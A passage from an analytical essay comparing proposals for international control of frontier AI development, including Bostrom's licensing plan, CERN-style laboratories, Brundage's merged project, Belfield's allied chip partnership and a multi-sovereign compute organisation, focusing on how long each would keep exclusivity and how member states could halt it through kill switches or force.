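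The many-company version has no exclusivity. Bostrom does not say how long exclusivity would last in the single-company version. It would rest on national licences rather than a treaty, so Congress could end the American part with an ordinary law. He intends the plan for the period before full superintelligence. Like Forethought, he hopes that people will then have AI advisers to help them design something better, but he sets no date for this.

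### Treaty promises and property rights

Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt any American promise to renegotiate. In written agreements in 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill committed to continue "full cooperation" on the atomic bomb after the war unless both countries agreed to stop. Once the bomb worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. Britain then had to recreate it at great expense.

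The case resembles Forethought's draft more closely than Intelsat does in one important way, because the promise concerned what would happen after the project succeeded, and success made the stronger partner more powerful. A treaty approved by the Senate would be a stronger commitment than those wartime agreements, but Congress could still override it within the United States, because American courts follow a later statute when it conflicts with a treaty. A future Congress could vote to ignore the 2045 deadline, and the other members would have no remedy in an American court.

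Shareholders have more protection. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions. During the Great Depression, for example, the government cancelled contract terms that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation by five votes to four. He concludes that property rights may be a more stable basis for international participation than a treaty.

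That conclusion is convincing for investors' money but less so for the right to build frontier AI. A court could order the government to compensate a French investor whose shares it had seized, but would have no reason to make the government let a French laboratory train a model above the limit. Investors' shares could be secure for decades while nobody else was allowed to compete with the company.

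A court also can't do much about a government with superintelligence that ignores its rulings. Bostrom accepts that no legal framework can withstand every political force, and suggests adding physical protections much like Forethought's. In his version of the kill switch, several countries would regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If two thirds of the countries had to stop sending before the machines shut down, no single government could stop the project or threaten to.

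Shares also have no expiry date. One reader objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise giving the founders and early investors of AGI companies extra influence over the universe, or even ownership of it, even though they had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could still redistribute some of the gains, for example with an extra 10 percent tax on incomes above $1 trillion. He opposed tax rates approaching 100 percent because they would amount to confiscation.

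## 2023 to 2026: CERN-style laboratories and pooled computing

Bostrom would leave AGI to regulated companies. In other plans, governments pool money, scientists and chips in a shared laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI". Most of these plans don't propose a monopoly, and CERN itself doesn't have one, though the name may suggest a single world project. Two plans for pooled computing come closer to exclusivity. One would give an American-led partnership first claim on the best chips, and the other would put most of the world's frontier computing under one organisation.

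### Joint projects that need outside developers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two joint projects. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves poorly. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, would give leading researchers enough computing power to study how to make advanced AI reliable.

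Neither project would stop anyone else from building frontier AI, and both would work with outside developers. The Collaborative might pay AI companies for access to their models, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. The Safety Project would get its models through agreements with the leading developers. Ho and colleagues worry that the Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from those companies, and suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company.

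Ho and colleagues would consider barring states from the Collaborative if they are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only states that accept a set of safety rules. An excluded state would not have access to the Collaborative's systems but could still build its own.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" also cites the atomic authority proposed after the Second World War, along with the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel, as a model for the Collaborative. The authority would have had a monopoly on dangerous work, but the paper uses it as an example of an international body that holds a powerful technology. One of the paper's arguments for the Collaborative assumes that a monopoly is out of reach. It cites estimates that the cost of the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If many groups could eventually train dangerous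 models, the Collaborative's systems could help to repair security flaws and detect misuse.

Ho and colleagues give no lifetime, funding period or review date for either project. Outsiders could develop frontier AI whether or not the projects continued, so both fall under "no exclusivity".

### Brundage's merger of frontier projects

In 2024 a former OpenAI policy researcher proposed something closer to a single world project. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, made the case for merging the efforts of many companies and countries into one civilian project, which would proceed in four overlapping steps:

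1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable.
3. They develop AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They distribute the benefits, and versions of the AI itself, around the world.

The project would cover only the most capable systems. Competing with it "may or may not be illegal, frowned upon, etc.," depending on how far the project has progressed. Early on, some countries might not have joined, and there might be no international law requiring them to stop building such systems. Members would then monitor them through surveillance and espionage. Brundage does not say at which step competition might become illegal or who would decide. His plan therefore starts without exclusivity and may add it later, for an unstated length of time.

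Until then, the project would depend on its lead over rivals. It could grow through small matching contributions. For example, one company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second might do the same, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. The project might also divide knowledge of its methods among its staff, so that one leaker could reveal only part of it. Brundage argues that with a large enough lead, the project could take its time over safety, since a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety.

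Brundage accepts that the number and competence of outside developers limit how long the project could slow down. If its closest rival is eighteen months behind, for example, the project would lose its lead by pausing for two years. He also allows that some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, may be dangerous no matter who is ahead, in which case a lead would only delay the danger. He hopes the project's AI could then help society defend itself, along with physical defences against biological threats. If those defences were too weak, members would have a strong reason to turn the lead into a legal ban.

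In case the project becomes an ineffective bureaucracy, Brundage asks, "How could the collaboration be wound down gracefully?" He doesn't answer the question. The fourth step could end the project's lead even if the project continued. In that step, members might publish model weights for anyone to use, though Brundage is unsure whether this should include the strongest model. Publishing that model would immediately and irreversibly give outsiders access to the frontier.

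### A European laboratory meant to add competitors

A blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, has almost the opposite aim. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) want Europe to have its own frontier laboratory because the world needs "multiple centers of innovation". They compare it to a greenhouse where a European technology industry could grow until it no longer needed help. The laboratory would license some of its models to companies and rent them spare computing power. The centre's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, also presents the laboratory as a way to encourage start-ups.

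The blueprint restricts access to the laboratory's work but does not bar development elsewhere. Full members, initially EU and EEA countries and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would have access only to less sensitive work.

Petropoulos and colleagues are more specific about the laboratory's funding than about its lifetime. They estimate that it needs €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. They warn that this funding cannot sustain the laboratory indefinitely, and they cite CERN as a model for longer commitments because its members promise at least seven years of funding. But CERN's guarantee expired in 1961, and the same clause would protect the new laboratory only for its first seven years.

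The blueprint gives AI chips an average life of four years, so chips bought in the third year would wear out around the seventh. Members would have to replace nearly all of the original equipment before any of them could leave.

The blueprint also provides for reviews triggered by events instead of dates. Under a "Responsible Governance Plan", the laboratory would decide in advance how to change its management if AI reached certain levels of ability. For example, it might require security clearances or centralize more decisions. These changes could make the laboratory much more secretive, but they would not restrict anyone outside it.

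The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (November 2025) has a similar purpose. It describes a plan by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others for mid-sized economies to cooperate. Without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them, these countries would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Such countries are trying to start developing frontier models, so they would probably gain more from open competition than from a rule that only one project may build them.

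### Whether a laboratory can slow down without exclusivity

A joint laboratory without exclusivity gives up the extra time that supporters of a monopoly see as its main benefit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much difference this might make. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period first improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but working faster makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone.

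In the main scenario, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months. A shared cap on the computing power they spend on this research would extend it to 69 months. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and much of the safety benefit is lost. Adding developers makes each of them compete harder.

These results support merging competitors, as Brundage proposes, rather than adding another, as the European blueprint does. A public laboratory might care less about the commercial prize than Gan's developers do, and so add less pressure. The figures also depend on the scenario, whose 18 months and 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from AI Futures Project. The comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact number of months.

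Gan's common rule slows everyone without making anyone the sole developer, so exclusivity is not the only way to gain time. But the rule must bind every serious competitor, and none of these laboratories would create such a limit by itself.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the companies accept four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. The accord therefore creates no exclusive project and leaves the companies free to compete.

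### An allied partnership with first claim on chips

Exclusivity could also come from the supply of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out four institutions, the last of which is a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western AI companies. He thinks the programme that developed the F-35 fighter is a closer model for the partnership than CERN, because frontier AI has military uses and the partnership would not include America's adversaries.

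The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership trains a frontier model.
3. If the pilot succeeds, it buys newer chips and trains larger models.
4. Private and national projects in the member countries join it.
5. It makes agreements with adversaries, which could include inspections.

In Belfield's fourth phase, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else, "for a specified period". He does not say how long that period would be, and it could cover either the whole arrangement or each new generation of chips. He says the phase would not work by "banning" private developers.

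The second reading fits the rest of his plan better. After training a model, the partnership could sell or transfer its chips to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries, since by then it would be buying the next generation. Belfield expects a decision about a new stage every one to two years. A company might receive 2030 chips in 2032, just as the partnership started using newer ones. The company's wait for each chip would be short, but it could stay a generation behind for as long as the partnership continued.

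A rule about new chips is a weaker barrier than a compute threshold, because a company could link more old chips and train a model as big as the partnership's. This would require spending more on equipment and electricity. Belfield expects that governments may come to require approval before any frontier training run, and these domestic regulations could stop an unsafe attempt. If the regulator approved the run, though, the chip rule would make it harder but not illegal.

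Cost might keep most companies out anyway. Belfield thinks a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much computation as GPT-4 used, could be possible by 2030. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as an H100 and about five gigawatts of electricity, and he expects it to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He uses this trend to answer the objection that the partnership would concentrate power. Only four or five large technology companies and their partners could compete at the frontier in 2024, and the partnership would reduce the number "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

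Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries outside the partnership could not import the most advanced chips unless an International AI Agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

| Who wants to build | What holds them back | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a member country | The partnership gets the newest chips first | The specified period ends, or the company joins the partnership |
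| A country without certified regulation | It cannot import the most advanced chips | The agency certifies its regulation |
| China | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | China gives assurances that other countries can verify |

Belfield says the chip agreement would give China a way to loosen today's controls, but that the partnership would "continue and deepen" the situation that keeps adversaries away from the frontier. If the partnership bought all the newest chips, China could import only older ones, even if it were certified. Belfield considers Chinese membership unlikely because of the risk of espionage.

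This barrier could also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Belfield says his proposals would make much less sense if extra computation stopped producing better models, or if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. He judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. But chip controls offer less protection against models that need little computation, such as the Chinese ones mentioned in the study of *A Narrow Path*.

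The partnership has no end date, but its members would have regular chances to stop, because each new data centre would need a fresh commitment of money. If they failed to agree, chipmakers would presumably look for other buyers, so a deadlock would tend to end the exclusivity, whereas under most treaties for an AI monopoly a deadlock prolongs it.

The United States would probably make the final decisions, while its allies could raise objections or withdraw. Belfield thinks the allies might threaten to build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. He doubts the threat would be fully credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. The plan is phased, but Belfield does not say how long its exclusive phase would last.

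### Putting most frontier computing in one place

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026 builds on MAGIC and would use more direct controls than Belfield's. States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) and gather most of the chips for frontier AI in one or a few closely monitored sites. They could begin with existing data centres and merge them over time. AI research above a compute threshold would be allowed only under the IOCCR's supervision. As with MAGIC, the threshold would fall as methods improved, so the exclusivity would cover more research.

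The organisation would control the chips that run AI models as well as those that train them. The strategy argues that limiting only development would leave states competing to use AI faster than their rivals. To keep up, a government might automate its army and economy, ignore democratic checks, and take people out of decisions because they slow the machines down. Monitoring how AI interacts with the outside world is meant to remove that pressure.

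An organisation that keeps exclusive control to prevent competition between states could keep it much longer than one that does so to solve a technical safety problem. Researchers might one day learn to make AI reliably follow instructions, but states would still have reasons to compete, so the organisation's members may never think it safe to give up control.

### What comes after the Coal and Steel Community model

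The organisation would at first have a strong executive, modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community. The executive could act quickly, subject to checks by the member governments and a parliament that could dismiss it. The author notes that the Community started quickly, with its institutions working little more than two years after France proposed it.

The strategy takes the Community's structure and speed but not its fifty-year term. It mentions fixed terms only for the organisation's leaders, whom the members would appoint. Omitting the fifty-year term removes a useful protection, because an organisation with no expiry date stays in place until somebody acts to end it.

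The strong executive is nevertheless meant to be temporary. As conditions stabilise and members learn to verify each other's behaviour, the organisation could move towards mainly monitoring. States would gradually regain control over more of the chips used to run AI. Changing quotas could divide computing power by population and need, so that today's leaders did not keep most of it permanently. The plan sets no date for this transition and does not specify who would judge that conditions were stable enough.

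The states could use the additional chips to run models that the organisation had developed, for purposes it had approved and could monitor, but the strategy does not promise them the right to train their own frontier models. A government might therefore control ten times as many chips as before and still have no more freedom to build a rival system. The strategy describes a phased project but does not state how long the project's exclusivity would last.

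### How member states could halt the organisation

The strategy would also let states stop the organisation by force if they had to. Members would share remote switches for the data centres, and a large enough minority could use them. The author gives about 30 percent of members as an example but would consider a threshold above half. The data centres would be in remote places, so that a state with suitable missiles could destroy them with few casualties if the wrong people took control of the organisation.

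| Power | Who could use it | Immediate effect on exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pause AI progress | A large enough minority of members | Nobody may advance the frontier |
| Switch off the data centres | Perhaps 30 percent of members | Nobody can use the affected chips |
| Destroy a data centre | One state with suitable weapons | The organisation loses part of its lead |

In an organisation with forty members, the 30 percent rule would let twelve shut down the data centres even if the other twenty-eight wanted to continue. The twelve could not, however, give themselves permission to train frontier models. If they kept the data centres shut, the organisation's monopoly would become a moratorium, and companies waiting to build would still have to wait.

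The switches could still help end exclusivity through bargaining. Twelve members might refuse to restart the data centres until the others agreed to raise the compute threshold or license outside laboratories. Forethought's proposed switches would have given this leverage only to the leaders of the founding countries, while the strategy gives it to any large enough group of members. Twelve members could also use it to demand a larger share of the computing power, which would leave the exclusivity in place.

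Destroying the data centres could end the arrangement. The organisation enforces its rules partly by controlling access to chips and the best models, and it would lose much of that power along with its equipment. States that had kept their own chips might then start building frontier AI. Exclusivity would end because nobody could enforce it, probably during a serious international crisis and without any agreement on what should follow.

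The organisation's own work could weaken this last check. It is allowed to develop defensive technology, and a good enough missile defence would also protect its data centres. The author thinks even a country as powerful as the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If that estimate also holds for the organisation, for several years states could still threaten to destroy its data centres, but after that they might have to rely on switches and votes.

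The same military balance affects whether countries would join and stay. The author wants France, the United Kingdom and other willing states to bring in reluctant powers by warning them that dangerous AI development could provoke intervention. Intervention would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and could escalate to missile strikes. The author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. A country that joined mainly because of these threats would have a reason to leave once it could defend itself against them.
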